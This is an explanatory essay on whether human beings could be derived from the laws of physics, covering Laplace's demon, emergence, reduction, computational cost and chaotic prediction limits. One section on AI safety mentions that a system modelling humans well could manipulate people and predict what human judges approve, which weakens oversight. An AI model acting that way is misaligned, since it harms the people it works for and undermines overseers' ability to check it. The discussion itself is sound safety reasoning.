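# Computational irreducibility and the derivation of human beings from physics

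## What would it mean to derive human beings from physics?

Human beings consist of atoms, and physicists have written down the laws that those atoms follow. People have long asked whether a reasoner who knew these laws could work out human beings from them without having observed one. Work on the question now draws on philosophy, physics, biology and computer science. Discussions usually start from a passage by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902).

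Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that could do the necessary mathematics. A single formula would give it the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon. Laplace wrote that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. On this view, the demon could calculate human actions as well as the movements of planets.

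### What the demon has and a real reasoner lacks

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three abilities of Laplace's demon. It can calculate as fast as it likes, it knows the true laws, and it knows the exact starting state of whatever it is predicting. If it lacked any one of these, its predictions might fail, for a different reason in each case.

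Of the three, a real reasoner comes closest to having the laws. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, the physicist Sean Carroll points out that physicists already know the basic laws of the world people meet without telescopes and particle accelerators. They still don't know how to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, or what dark matter is, but accounting for the everyday world doesn't require those answers. Carroll adds that physicists are far from fully understanding how the known laws play out.

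The starting state is much harder to obtain. Influences from outside can reach the Earth at up to the speed of light, so the Earth's state today does not by itself determine what happens here next month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predicting one month of events requires the state of everything within a sphere one light-month in radius. By the same reasoning, predicting an eighty-year human life from birth requires the state of every particle within eighty light-years, which no instrument could collect.

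The same entry reports that mathematical work of the last two centuries rules out a demon that is part of the world. No finite intelligence could have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world like ours, and neither could an infinite one that is part of that world. These limits don't count against determinism, the thesis that the laws and the state of things at one time fix everything afterwards. A world can be deterministic even if nobody in it can predict next week. If the laws involve chance, as quantum mechanics may or may not depending on the interpretation, the demon would still be useful, because it would give perfect probabilities instead of certainties, as Frigg and colleagues note.

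Laplace's own example, the return of Halley's comet, is much more modest than his demon. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one object and predicted its return. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it, and put its closest approach to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759. The comet did return that year, a triumph for the law of gravity. But Clairaut started from recorded sightings of that same comet. A derivation from physics alone, whether of a comet or a person, would use only the laws and calculation, with no measurements of the thing derived. Nobody has ever derived Halley's comet in this strict sense.

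### The ladder from chemistry to people

Deriving human beings from physics is too much to do in one step, so it helps to divide the task into stages. The first is chemistry: which atoms bind together, in what shapes, and how the resulting substances react. Next come cells, then evolution, which needs things that copy themselves with variations. After evolution come minds, and finally particular people, with their languages and names. A reasoner starting from the laws of physics needs to get at least something right at each stage before trying the next.

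In *More is different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) arranged the sciences in a similar ladder, from particle physics through chemistry and cell biology to psychology and the social sciences. The things each science studies obey the laws of the science below it. Anderson fully accepted this, but he denied that being able to reduce everything to simple laws means being able to start from those laws and rebuild the world, because new concepts and regularities appear on every rung and somebody has to find them. He suggested that an ordinary crystal might puzzle an intelligent being made of gas on Jupiter more deeply than the strangest liquids puzzle us.

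His best evidence is superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance in certain very cold materials. Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. This delay may reflect only the limits of those physicists, and a better reasoner might have found the explanation much sooner. But the physicists also had help that a derivation from physics alone forbids. They had already seen superconductors in the laboratory, so they knew that there was something to explain and roughly what the answer had to look like. Predicting superconductivity with no hint that it exists is harder than explaining it after seeing it.

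Even people who admire Anderson's argument disagree somewhat about how strong a conclusion it supports. The summary of *Fifty years of ‘More is different’* (2022), in which eight scientists describe emergent phenomena from their own fields, states that we cannot infer chemistry from physics. Anderson was slightly more careful, saying he expected such synthesis to be "all but impossible". The difference matters a great deal when the reasoner may be much more capable than a person.

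### Kinds and instances

The top rung of the ladder differs from the others because it concerns an instance, a particular case that occurred, rather than a kind, a general type of thing. This difference is separate from difficulty. A reasoner who derives that some species will come to use language, given enough planets and enough time, has derived a claim about a kind. A claim about an instance would be that *Homo sapiens* will come to use language on Earth, and that Pierre-Simon Laplace will be born in Normandy in 1749 and write about a demon.

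We can derive kinds of things from laws alone, but not particular facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reason: under determinism, particular facts follow from the laws together with earlier particular facts, and those follow from still earlier ones, back to a beginning (if there was one) that the laws leave unexplained. For example, the law of gravity gives the possible shapes of a comet's orbit, but not the fact that a comet was near the sun in 1682.

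The demon avoids this problem because it is given the whole starting state and can calculate instances. A real reasoner without that state has to settle for deriving kinds, though it may do quite well with them. There is no sharp line between kinds and instances. "A species that uses language" can become "a species that uses language and walks on two legs", then "and has five fingers on each hand", then "and counts in tens". Each addition narrows the kind and brings it closer to an instance. How far down such a list a reasoner could get from the laws is an open question, and the question is different for each detail.

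People who say that a sufficiently intelligent being could "derive humans" seldom say which end of the list they mean. The claim is worth arguing about at the vague end, but at the specific end it is false unless the being has also been observing the world.

### Missing information, growing error and the cost of calculation

The obstacle just described is missing information, since the laws do not contain the particular facts. A faster computer would not supply them. A reasoner could get them by measurement, but one who measures the thing in question is no longer deriving it from physics alone.

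If a reasoner's facts are slightly inexact, the errors grow. Frigg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary pond of fish and two apprentices to the demon, both able to calculate without limit. The Senior Apprentice has the true law of the fish population but knows only roughly how many fish there are at the start. The Freshman has the same rough starting number and a slightly wrong law as well. If *r* is the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, the Freshman's law makes next week's fraction 4*r*(1 − *r*). The true law contains a small extra term, and the two laws' predictions never differ by more than about 0.005 over a single week.

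Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values, all consistent with the same imprecise observation, through both laws. The two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but barely overlapped after eight. By then the Senior Apprentice could no longer predict the exact number of fish, but her probabilities were still sound, while the Freshman confidently expected outcomes that did not happen.

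The pond was chosen because its population is hard to predict, and predictions about planets take far longer to go wrong. The Freshman can't predict the pond's particular history, but he still gets its general behavior right, since under both laws the pond swings irregularly between almost empty and almost full.

Even a reasoner with perfect data would face the difficulty of calculation. The physicist Paul Dirac saw this problem early. *From digital hype to analogue reality* (Coveney and Highfield, 2020) quotes his remark that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the difficulty was "only" that they lead to equations too complicated to solve.

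Quantum mechanics describes a molecule with *N* electrons using a single wave function that covers all the electrons jointly. Each electron has three coordinates, so the wave function depends on 3*N* coordinates. Walter Kohn (1999), in his *Nobel Lecture*, roughly estimated how many numbers are needed to specify such a function. If capturing the dependence on one coordinate takes *p* numbers, then two coordinates take *p* × *p*, and all 3*N* take *p* to the power 3*N*. Kohn guessed that *p* lies between 3 and 10.

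The amount of computation grows exponentially, because each added particle multiplies it. With polynomial growth, it rises only as a fixed power of the number of particles, such as *N* cubed. The table compares the two, taking *p* as 10 and allowing one step of calculation for each number. The last column assumes an exascale computer, which performs 10^18 steps a second.

| Particles (*N*) | *N* cubed | 10 to the power 3*N* | Time for the exponential calculation |
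|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10^30 | about 32,000 years |
| 11 | 1,331 | 10^33 | about 32 million years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10^300 | about 10^274 years |

The same machine would finish the million steps in the bottom row of the *N* cubed column in a trillionth of a second. A computer a thousand times faster could handle ten times as many particles if the calculation takes *N* cubed steps, but only one more particle if it takes 10 to the power 3*N* steps.

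Even with Kohn's lower guess of *p* = 3, describing a hundred electrons takes about 10^143 numbers (he rounded this up to 10^150), and a human body has vastly more than a hundred electrons. The accessible universe has only about 10^80 protons and neutrons on which to record the numbers.

These figures describe the computation needed by one method, and another method may need less. Kohn gave them in a lecture about an alternative. Chemists seldom want the whole wave function. They want an energy, or the average density of electrons at each point, and these depend on only a few variables. Density functional theory, the approximation for which Kohn shared the Nobel Prize, works with the density directly, and its computing time grows roughly as *N* squared or *N* cubed. But some processes may be computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find their outcome with less work than running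 them step by step.

### Why the question comes up for AI

Some AI safety researchers have asked whether a powerful system could be useful while modelling people as little as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for more work on such systems. A system with a good psychological model of humans can manipulate them more easily. It is also harder to check, because if it can predict what human judges will approve, their approval is weaker evidence that a design is good. In 2020 Evan Hubinger described a similar proposal called STEM AI, which would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its inner workings to make sure it is not modelling anything else.

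Such plans depend partly on whether the model could reconstruct people from the science alone, and partly on how free that science is of clues about them. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that even very abstract tasks leak a little information about whoever set them. An exercise that counts in tens and measures in metres hints at its writers' hands and size. Such a hint is a faint measurement rather than a derivation from physics, and it supplies the particular facts that no amount of calculation can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, has claimed that a superintelligence could get much further on scraps of evidence than people imagine. Derivation and hints work together, because the more a system can work out from physical laws about the right kind of creature, the fewer hints it needs to identify humans in particular.

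## Do the physical facts settle the facts about life and minds?

The amount of computation that Kohn estimated would not stop a reasoner that could calculate without limit. Such a reasoner might still fail to work out life and minds if the physical facts don't settle everything about them. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad tested this possibility by imagining a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks.

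Broad argued that if chemistry follows from the laws that govern particles, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine under an electric discharge to form ammonia, that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water. The archangel could also predict how ammonia would change the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not know that ammonia has its pungent smell, or any smell, unless someone told him or he smelled it himself.

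### Could the archangel deduce chemistry and life?

Broad was not sure that the archangel would get even that far. He argued that to explain a whole from its parts, we need to know how the parts behave separately and the law by which those behaviours combine. Knowing the parts does not give us that law. For example, two taps that draw on the same pipe may each fill a tank at a known rate, but opening both will not fill it at the sum of those rates. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict from its design how it will run, because we have learned the relevant laws from other arrangements of springs and wheels. Chemists in 1925 had no such general law for silver chloride, so they learned its properties by studying samples. If no such law existed, the archangel would have to do the same.

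Broad thought that breathing and reproduction might depend on similar laws, which nobody could discover without observing living things. Philosophers now use the name strong emergence for the view that some wholes have properties that nobody could deduce from their parts, even in principle. (In weak emergence the deduction is possible, but only by simulating every step.)

Quantum mechanics soon counted against Broad's view of chemistry. Erwin Schrödinger published the theory's basic equation in 1926, and a year later Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind. The same theory covers silver and chlorine, so there is a general law of chemical combination after all. Broad had allowed for this, writing that an apparently emergent law within the physical world might always reflect our ignorance of microscopic structure or our weakness at mathematics.

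Broad's argument about life was weaker. Every machine whose origin we know had a designer, and he saw no reason why matter should form machine-like arrangements by itself. He therefore preferred to think that organisms are not machines, and that matter has some natural tendency to form organisms. But natural selection can build up machine-like arrangements without a designer, once there are things that copy themselves with variations.

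Zwirn writes in *Explaining Emergence* (2023) that nobody now defends the old British view that new forces appear when matter is arranged in certain ways. Strong emergence in general still has some defenders. Rani Lill Anjum and Stephen Mumford, for example, argued in 2017 that emergent wholes change the causal powers of their parts.

Broad's definition also faces a logical difficulty, which Elanor Taylor named the collapse problem. *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* (Fritzman 2024) tries to answer it. If silver and chlorine combine to make silver chloride, then silver already has the property of combining with chlorine in this way. Anyone with complete knowledge of silver would know about that property and could deduce the compound from it. Broad accepted this description, but pointed out that nobody could learn of the property without putting silver and chlorine together.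 His point is the one that matters for a derivation from physics alone, because a fact that we can learn only from the compound is a measurement of the thing derived, even if we list it among the properties of silver.

### Bridge laws, money and jade

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel set out what it would take to derive one science from another. The laws of the higher science usually contain terms, such as "temperature", that the lower science lacks. Reduction therefore needs bridge laws, which connect the terms of the two sciences. The higher laws should then follow logically from the lower laws and the bridge laws.

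Nagel's main example was heat. Suppose that *N* molecules bounce around in a box of volume *V*, with an average kinetic energy *E*. Newton's laws give the pressure *P* on the walls:

*PV* = (2/3)*NE*

Experiments on thin gases give a different formula, in which *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant:

*PV* = *NkT*

The two formulas agree if *E* = (3/2)*kT*, and this bridge law turns a result about molecules into a law about temperature. Physicists found it when they already had both formulas, one of which came from measuring gases. A reasoner with only Newton's laws would have to notice for itself that average kinetic energy is worth naming. It might well notice this, since it could calculate that two gases in contact exchange energy until their average kinetic energies are equal.

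Jerry Fodor argued in "Special Sciences" (1974) that most sciences will never have bridge laws as neat as this one. For example, according to Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives out good. But money can consist of shells, coins, banknotes or a signature on a cheque, and these have nothing physical in common that sets them apart from everything else. A bridge law for "payment" would have to list every physical form a payment could take, and the list has no obvious end. Beliefs raise the same problem if creatures with very different brains can share a belief. Fodor accepted that each particular payment or belief is a physical event, but denied that the laws about payments or beliefs match up with laws of physics.

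Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that this threatens the higher sciences more than it threatens reduction. His example was jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the samples we have tested were jadeite, the results give us no reason to expect the same of nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term to use in a scientific law. Pain may likewise be one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. In that case, there is a separate science of pain for each kind of creature rather than a single one, and each can reduce to physics on its own.

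Kim's argument works less well for money. Gresham's law holds for shells as well as coins, because people keep the money they value more and spend the rest, whatever the money is made of.

Kim later proposed a kind of reduction that needs no bridge laws. We first define a thing by what it does. A gene, for example, is whatever passes traits from parents to offspring. We then look for what does this in a given creature, find DNA, and use its chemistry to explain how it passes traits on. This method suits a reasoner who starts from physics, because the definition mentions no particular material. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim concluded that we can reduce beliefs and desires this way, but not how experiences feel.

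Even if Fodor is right, the archangel can still calculate the path of every coin, but he might lack the idea of a payment. Without it, he would correctly predict every purchase in a market but have no short way to explain why the good coins had disappeared.

### Physicists on explaining and constructing

Physicists have had a similar argument. Anderson wrote that the more particle physicists discover about the fundamental laws, the less relevant those laws seem to the problems of the rest of science. In Physics Today's *Questions and Answers with Philip W. Anderson*, he described his essay as an early attack on a "naive reductionist philosophy", the view that the most significant task of science is to find the underlying laws. He added that Steven Weinberg had argued for that philosophy much more subtly than others had.

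Robert Laughlin and David Pines developed Anderson's side in "The Theory of Everything" (2000). Their title refers to the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei, which covers nearly everything in daily life and which nobody can solve accurately for more than about ten particles. Their more interesting argument concerns exact results. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field has a sideways electrical resistance that depends only on Planck's constant, the charge of the electron and a simple number. This holds to within a few parts in a billion, although every sample contains different impurities. An approximate calculation that started from the atoms would not reveal that the result is exact. Laughlin and Pines concluded that the exactness comes from higher organising principles, which would survive a change in the microscopic laws. (Renormalization,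 a mathematical method for finding which small-scale details matter at larger scales, accounts for many cases of this kind.)

But Laughlin himself found the principle in 1981, a year after Klaus von Klitzing discovered the quantum Hall effect. He explained why the effect is exact with a general argument from quantum mechanics that does not follow individual electrons. So a good enough reasoner can get from the laws to an organising principle without solving the full equation. However, Laughlin, like the physicists who explained superconductivity, already knew what effect he had to explain.

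In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Weinberg defended reductionism as a claim about explanation. He began with a piece of chalk, which is white because it absorbs little visible light. This follows from the energies that its electrons can have, which follow from quantum mechanics and the properties of electrons and nuclei. Weinberg thought that if we keep asking why, we move towards the same few laws wherever we start. He did not think that particle physics would help anyone to do chemistry, and he accepted that historical accidents also shaped the world.

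The two sides hardly disagree about what the world is like. Anderson reported that most working scientists accept without question that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. All four physicists think that once the electrons and nuclei are in place, so are the crystal, the cell and the brain. They disagree about whether the laws of particles explain these things, and about whether anyone could construct them from those laws. The dispute also involved money, since Weinberg urged Congress to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, and Anderson argued against it.

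### What would an ideal reasoner have to start with?

Philosophers have tried to specify which truths would let an ideal reasoner work out all the others. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, start with P, the set of all truths about fundamental particles and fields, together with the laws of physics. They ask whether P implies ordinary truths such as "water covers much of this planet" and "there are many living beings", meaning that someone who knew P could reach these truths by reasoning alone.

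P is not quite enough, because it does not rule out nonphysical angels, for example. Chalmers and Jackson therefore add T, the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the other truths on the list require.

P also resembles a map with no "you are here" mark. If one planet had seas of H2O and another had seas of a lookalike liquid, XYZ, P would describe both planets, but the people on them could not tell from P which one was theirs. So Chalmers and Jackson add a statement, I, of who the reasoner is and what time it is now.

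Last, they add Q, all the truths about what conscious experiences are like. Many philosophers think P does not imply these. If they are right, P may also fail to imply many other truths, because we apply words like "red" and "hot", and perhaps "water", partly by how things look and feel.

The argument that PQTI, the combined list, implies the ordinary truths has two steps. First, a reasoner who knows the mass, position and velocity of every particle can work out the shapes, masses and movements of large objects, which involves only a change of scale. The reasoner then knows how each body of liquid looks and behaves, what it consists of and where it is. Second, anyone who knows all this and has the concept of water can tell whether the liquid is water.

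Chalmers and Jackson do not think this requires a definition of water. They compare the concept of water with that of knowledge. Suppose Smith has good reason to think that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most people agree that Smith's belief was true but was not knowledge, although when Chalmers and Jackson wrote, philosophers had failed for four decades to produce an accepted definition of knowledge.

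In *Constructing the World* (2012), Chalmers extended the idea to all truths. According to his scrutability thesis, an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from a compact set of basic truths that uses only a limited range of concepts. PQTI is a leading candidate for this set, and Chalmers also looks for smaller ones.

This helps a reasoner who has only the laws less than it may seem to. P includes the position of every atom in Laplace's body throughout his life. A reasoner given P has to recognise a person in that list, which is much easier than predicting from the laws that there would be one. The scrutability thesis is about whether life and minds need any ingredient beyond the basic truths.

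Whether Q has to be on the list is the same kind of question Broad raised about ammonia. In 1982 Jackson had told a similar story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red. According to a review of the essay collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, Daniel Dennett replies that Mary would learn nothing, and that we fail to imagine what complete physical knowledge would be like. The collection also includes a physicalist answer by Jackson, who had changed his mind.

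In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Joseph Levine takes a position between these, arguing that such stories do not prove that experience is non-physical but do show that we cannot explain in physical terms how it feels. Some physicalists reply that this explanatory gap comes only from the special concepts we use to think about our own experiences. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers answers that no features of these concepts can both account for the gap and be explained physically.

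Nobody has settled this dispute, but it may matter less for deriving human beings than for the philosophy of mind. Broad granted that his archangel could predict what happens in the nerves behind the nose. If the same laws govern the rest of the brain, the archangel could also predict that people will wrinkle their noses and complain that ammonia stinks. He could then predict all human behaviour, including everything people say about their experiences, without knowing what a smell is like.

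### Does even water follow from physics?

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999) denied that the physical truths imply even the truths about water. They imagined giving a complete theory of physics, and a particle-level description of some boiling water, to a woman who does not know that water consists of molecules. They argued that she could not deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows the water around her is made of something else. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks the "you are here" mark, which their list contains.

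Block and Stalnaker also described "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that plays the same role as molecular motion. Physics alone cannot rule it out. Chalmers and Jackson agree, and they rule it out with T, which they never claimed was part of physics.

Block and Stalnaker raised a more troublesome objection. They suspected that when we decide what counts as water in an imagined case, we rely on things we have learned from science, such as that the world is fairly simple. If so, a reasoner who derives facts about water from facts about particles is using observations that are not in PQTI. Chalmers and Jackson answer that we can also decide what would count as water in a world that is not simple, and a belief that is false of that world can't justify our decision about it. If simplicity does matter for our own world, the reasoner can work out from PQTI that our world is simple.

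*Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that the reasoner needs principles connecting descriptions of particles with words like "water", and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these principles without making their claim trivial.

Polger explains in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* why water matters to this debate. Some well-known arguments against physicalism rely on a contrast between water, which physics supposedly explains completely, and consciousness, which it supposedly doesn't. If the truths about water don't follow from physics either, consciousness no longer looks special.

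The objection about concepts makes little difference for a reasoner who starts from physics. Chalmers and Jackson give their reasoner the concept of water from the beginning. An archangel who had never met an English speaker would still know where all the H2O was and how it behaved. Since P also covers the movements of English speakers, he could work out which liquid they ask for when they say "water".

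### An argument from the halting problem

*A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem* (Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes, 2025) defends strong emergence with a result from computer science. It assumes that the universe works like a computer that can carry out only a finite number of steps in its lifetime. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program. Some programs would stop only after more steps than such a universe can carry out, and for some of these, no shortcut is short enough for it to run either.

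Someone with a small computer could nevertheless check the answer. In "MIP* = RE" (2021), Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that a verifier can check it by questioning several provers who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. If the program stops, provers who know that it stops can convince her, and her own work does not grow with the program's running time.

Murialdo and colleagues illustrate this sort of proof with a blind woman who holds two marbles that feel identical. A man tells her they differ in colour. She either swaps them behind her back or leaves them as they are, then asks him which is which. If he can't really see a difference, his chance of being right *N* times in a row is 1 in 2 to the power *N*, which after 40 rounds is about one in a trillion.

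A robot could act as the verifier and flap its wings whenever the provers convinced it. A fact that nothing in the universe could calculate would then seem to have a physical effect. Murialdo and colleagues list six conditions that would together make such a fact strongly emergent, and argue that five hold. The sixth is that someone inside the universe can discover the evidence for the fact without help from outside. For this condition they offer only analogies and imagined cases, such as people with an innate ability to tell which programs stop. They think it unlikely that anybody has this ability.

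Laplace's demon, which can calculate without limit, would have no trouble with any of this, because it could run the program until it stopped. Murialdo and colleagues deliberately set aside the older definition of strong emergence, as whatever the demon could not predict, and ask what a large but finite computer could not predict. They also grant that the answer probably follows from the physical facts. In their case, then, the physical facts leave nothing open, and the answer is unpredictable only because the calculation is too large.

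The conclusion is doubtful even for a finite universe. The robot's next movement depends on its circuits and the messages that reach it, and can be computed in few steps without first solving the halting problem. Murialdo and colleagues imagine two universes that are alike in everything anyone could calculate within them, including the messages, but the program stops in only one of them, and so the robots behave differently. But identical machines with identical inputs behave identically, and whether a program stops is a mathematical fact that cannot vary between universes. If people could sense which programs stop, we should suspect that the universe is not a finite computer, a possibility Murialdo and colleagues allow.

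They are more convincing when they point out that nobody has tested reductionism by direct calculation at the human scale. By their estimate, the largest simulations follow about a billion atoms and fall short of that scale by a factor of about 10^15. The evidence that ordinary physics governs living bodies is less direct. Around 1900, for example, Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy from their food to within about one percent. His result does not rule out an unknown force that conserves energy, but nobody has found one.

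## How far ahead can a chaotic world be predicted?

Even if the physical facts determine everything people do, predicting a particular event requires measurements, and no measurement is exact. Often this does little harm. If we misjudge a train's speed by one percent, the error in our estimate of its position grows only in proportion to the time that passes. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even though the system follows fixed laws.

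Suppose the starting error is δ and it grows at a rate λ. After a time *t* the error is δ × e^(λ*t*). If we can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ. Solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Because the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, measuring a million times more precisely adds only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, Lyapunov times. Another million-fold improvement adds the same amount again.

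In the imaginary fish pond of Frigg and colleagues, errors double every week on average under the Freshman's law. A fish count accurate to one part in a thousand therefore allows predictions for about ten weeks, and one accurate to one part in a billion allows them for about thirty.

### Collisions and quantum uncertainty

Colliding balls amplify errors very quickly. If a billiard ball strikes another slightly to the left of where we expected, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and by the next collision it is much further from its expected position. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate that each collision multiplies the error by 1 + 2*l*/*r*, where *r* is the ball's radius and *l* is the distance it travels between collisions. For a ball with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travels a metre between collisions, the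 factor is about 70.

Quantum mechanics puts a lower limit on the starting error. The more exactly we fix where a ball is, the less we can know about its sideways speed, and so about where it will be a metre later. The best compromise leaves an uncertainty of about 5 × 10^-17 metres in the point of impact, roughly a thirtieth of the width of a proton. The uncertainty grows to about a nanometre after four collisions, almost half a millimetre after seven, and the radius of the ball after eight. Nobody could then predict which ball it will hit next, even with perfect knowledge of the starting state.

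Albrecht and Phillips applied the same formula to other systems. The growth factors below follow from their figures.

| System | Radius | Distance between collisions | Growth per collision | Collisions until quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 1 m | 2 m | 5 | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 2.9 cm | 1 m | 70 | 8 |
| Water molecules at body temperature | 0.3 nm | 0.54 nm | 4.6 | fewer than 1 |
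| Nitrogen molecules in air | 0.16 nm | 340 nm | about 4,250 | fewer than 1 |

The uncertainty in a nitrogen molecule's position is many times the molecule's radius before its first collision. Very weak outside forces would also spoil a forecast. The physicist Michael Berry estimated in 1978 that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make an air molecule's path unpredictable after about fifty collisions, which take less than a ten-millionth of a second.

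Albrecht and Phillips think that all the randomness we meet in practice, including that of a coin toss, comes from quantum mechanics. The timing of signals in human nerves varies by about a millisecond, perhaps because of the random motion of molecules in the surrounding water. They calculate that this variation changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, which is enough to make the result random. But they assume a coin that spins more than 600 times a second. At 40 times a second, which is closer to a real toss, the rotation would change by only about three hundredths of a turn. Their argument about nerves doesn't depend on the coin. If quantum events affect when nerves fire, they may sometimes tip a finely balanced decision, and Laplace's demon might then be able to predict only the probabilities of what a person will do.

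### Planets and black holes

The solar system is chaotic too, but its Lyapunov time is about 5 million years. Suppose we know the Earth's position to within a kilometre and want to predict it to within 1.5 million kilometres, or one percent of its distance from the sun. The formula gives a horizon of about 71 million years. Knowing the position to within a millimetre would extend this to about 140 million. In practice the limit is lower, and Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, puts it at a few tens of millions of years.

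The sun has about 5 billion years left. To predict the Earth's position that far ahead, we would need a starting error about 10^434 times smaller than the error we could tolerate in the prediction. That starting error would be far below the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, at which physicists expect their current theories of space to fail.

In *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, Laskar and Gastineau (2009) therefore calculated many possible futures instead of one, running 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years. According to The Register (2009), the starting positions of Mercury differed in steps of only 0.38 millimetres. In about one percent of the runs, Mercury's orbit stretched enough to allow a collision. In one run, the whole inner solar system became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau examined 201 variations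 of that run, and the Paris Observatory reports that Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them and Venus hit the Earth in 18.

Those collisions with the Earth may be partly due to errors in the calculation. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) reports that the Earth's orbit stayed stable in all 1,600 of its simulations, and questions whether the 2009 runs followed Mercury's close approaches accurately enough. The risk to Mercury is better supported. In *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021), 42 of 10,560 solutions ended in a collision, all of them between Mercury and Venus, which puts the probability between 0.28 and 0.57 percent. We therefore know the odds of Mercury's survival fairly well, although nobody can say whether it will survive.

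Three bodies of similar mass can be much less predictable than planets. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated three equal masses falling together from rest until one escaped, then reversed the motion to check whether the bodies returned to where they had started. With ordinary computer precision, about half of 1,212 starting arrangements failed because rounding errors had grown too large. More precision helped, but by their formula, halving the number of failures takes ten billion times more precision.

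They then considered three black holes, each a million times as massive as the sun and about three light-years apart. Up to 5 percent of such systems would fail the test even if the errors were no larger than the Planck length. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, put the figure at about 30 percent for black holes that are already moving at the start. They add that the pull of other bodies would usually spoil a prediction before errors as small as the Planck length did.

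For other starting positions, a tiny change does not affect the outcome. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) finds these regular regions among the chaotic ones at every scale examined, including below the Planck length.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

According to the horizon formula, we can always predict further ahead by measuring more precisely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the weather, because errors about smaller features grow faster. An error about a cloud matters within hours, and an error about a large storm within days.

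As a rough illustration, suppose an error the size of a storm takes 7 days to spread across the globe, a smaller error takes 3.5 days to grow to the size of a storm, and each further step down in size takes half as long as the one above. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days, however small the first error was. Meteorologists often reserve "butterfly effect" for this stronger kind of unpredictability.

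Detailed simulations support Lorenz. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe how tiny errors completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, then spread outwards and reach the largest scales after about two weeks. The exact figure is less certain. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the two-week figure to a 1966 estimate from an early computer model and point out that more recent simulations give about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

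Forecasters now also use machine-learned models, which predict the weather from patterns in about 40 years of past data. These often beat the physics-based models at forecasts of up to ten days. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For 732 dates and times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In a set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over a longer period, some skill lasted for 33 days.

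A real forecaster could not do this, because it requires knowing the outcome. GraphCast is also chaotic, so small adjustments can steer its forecasts a long way, and some of the improvement may come from this steering. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. On the other hand, the starting state they could adjust contains only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce.

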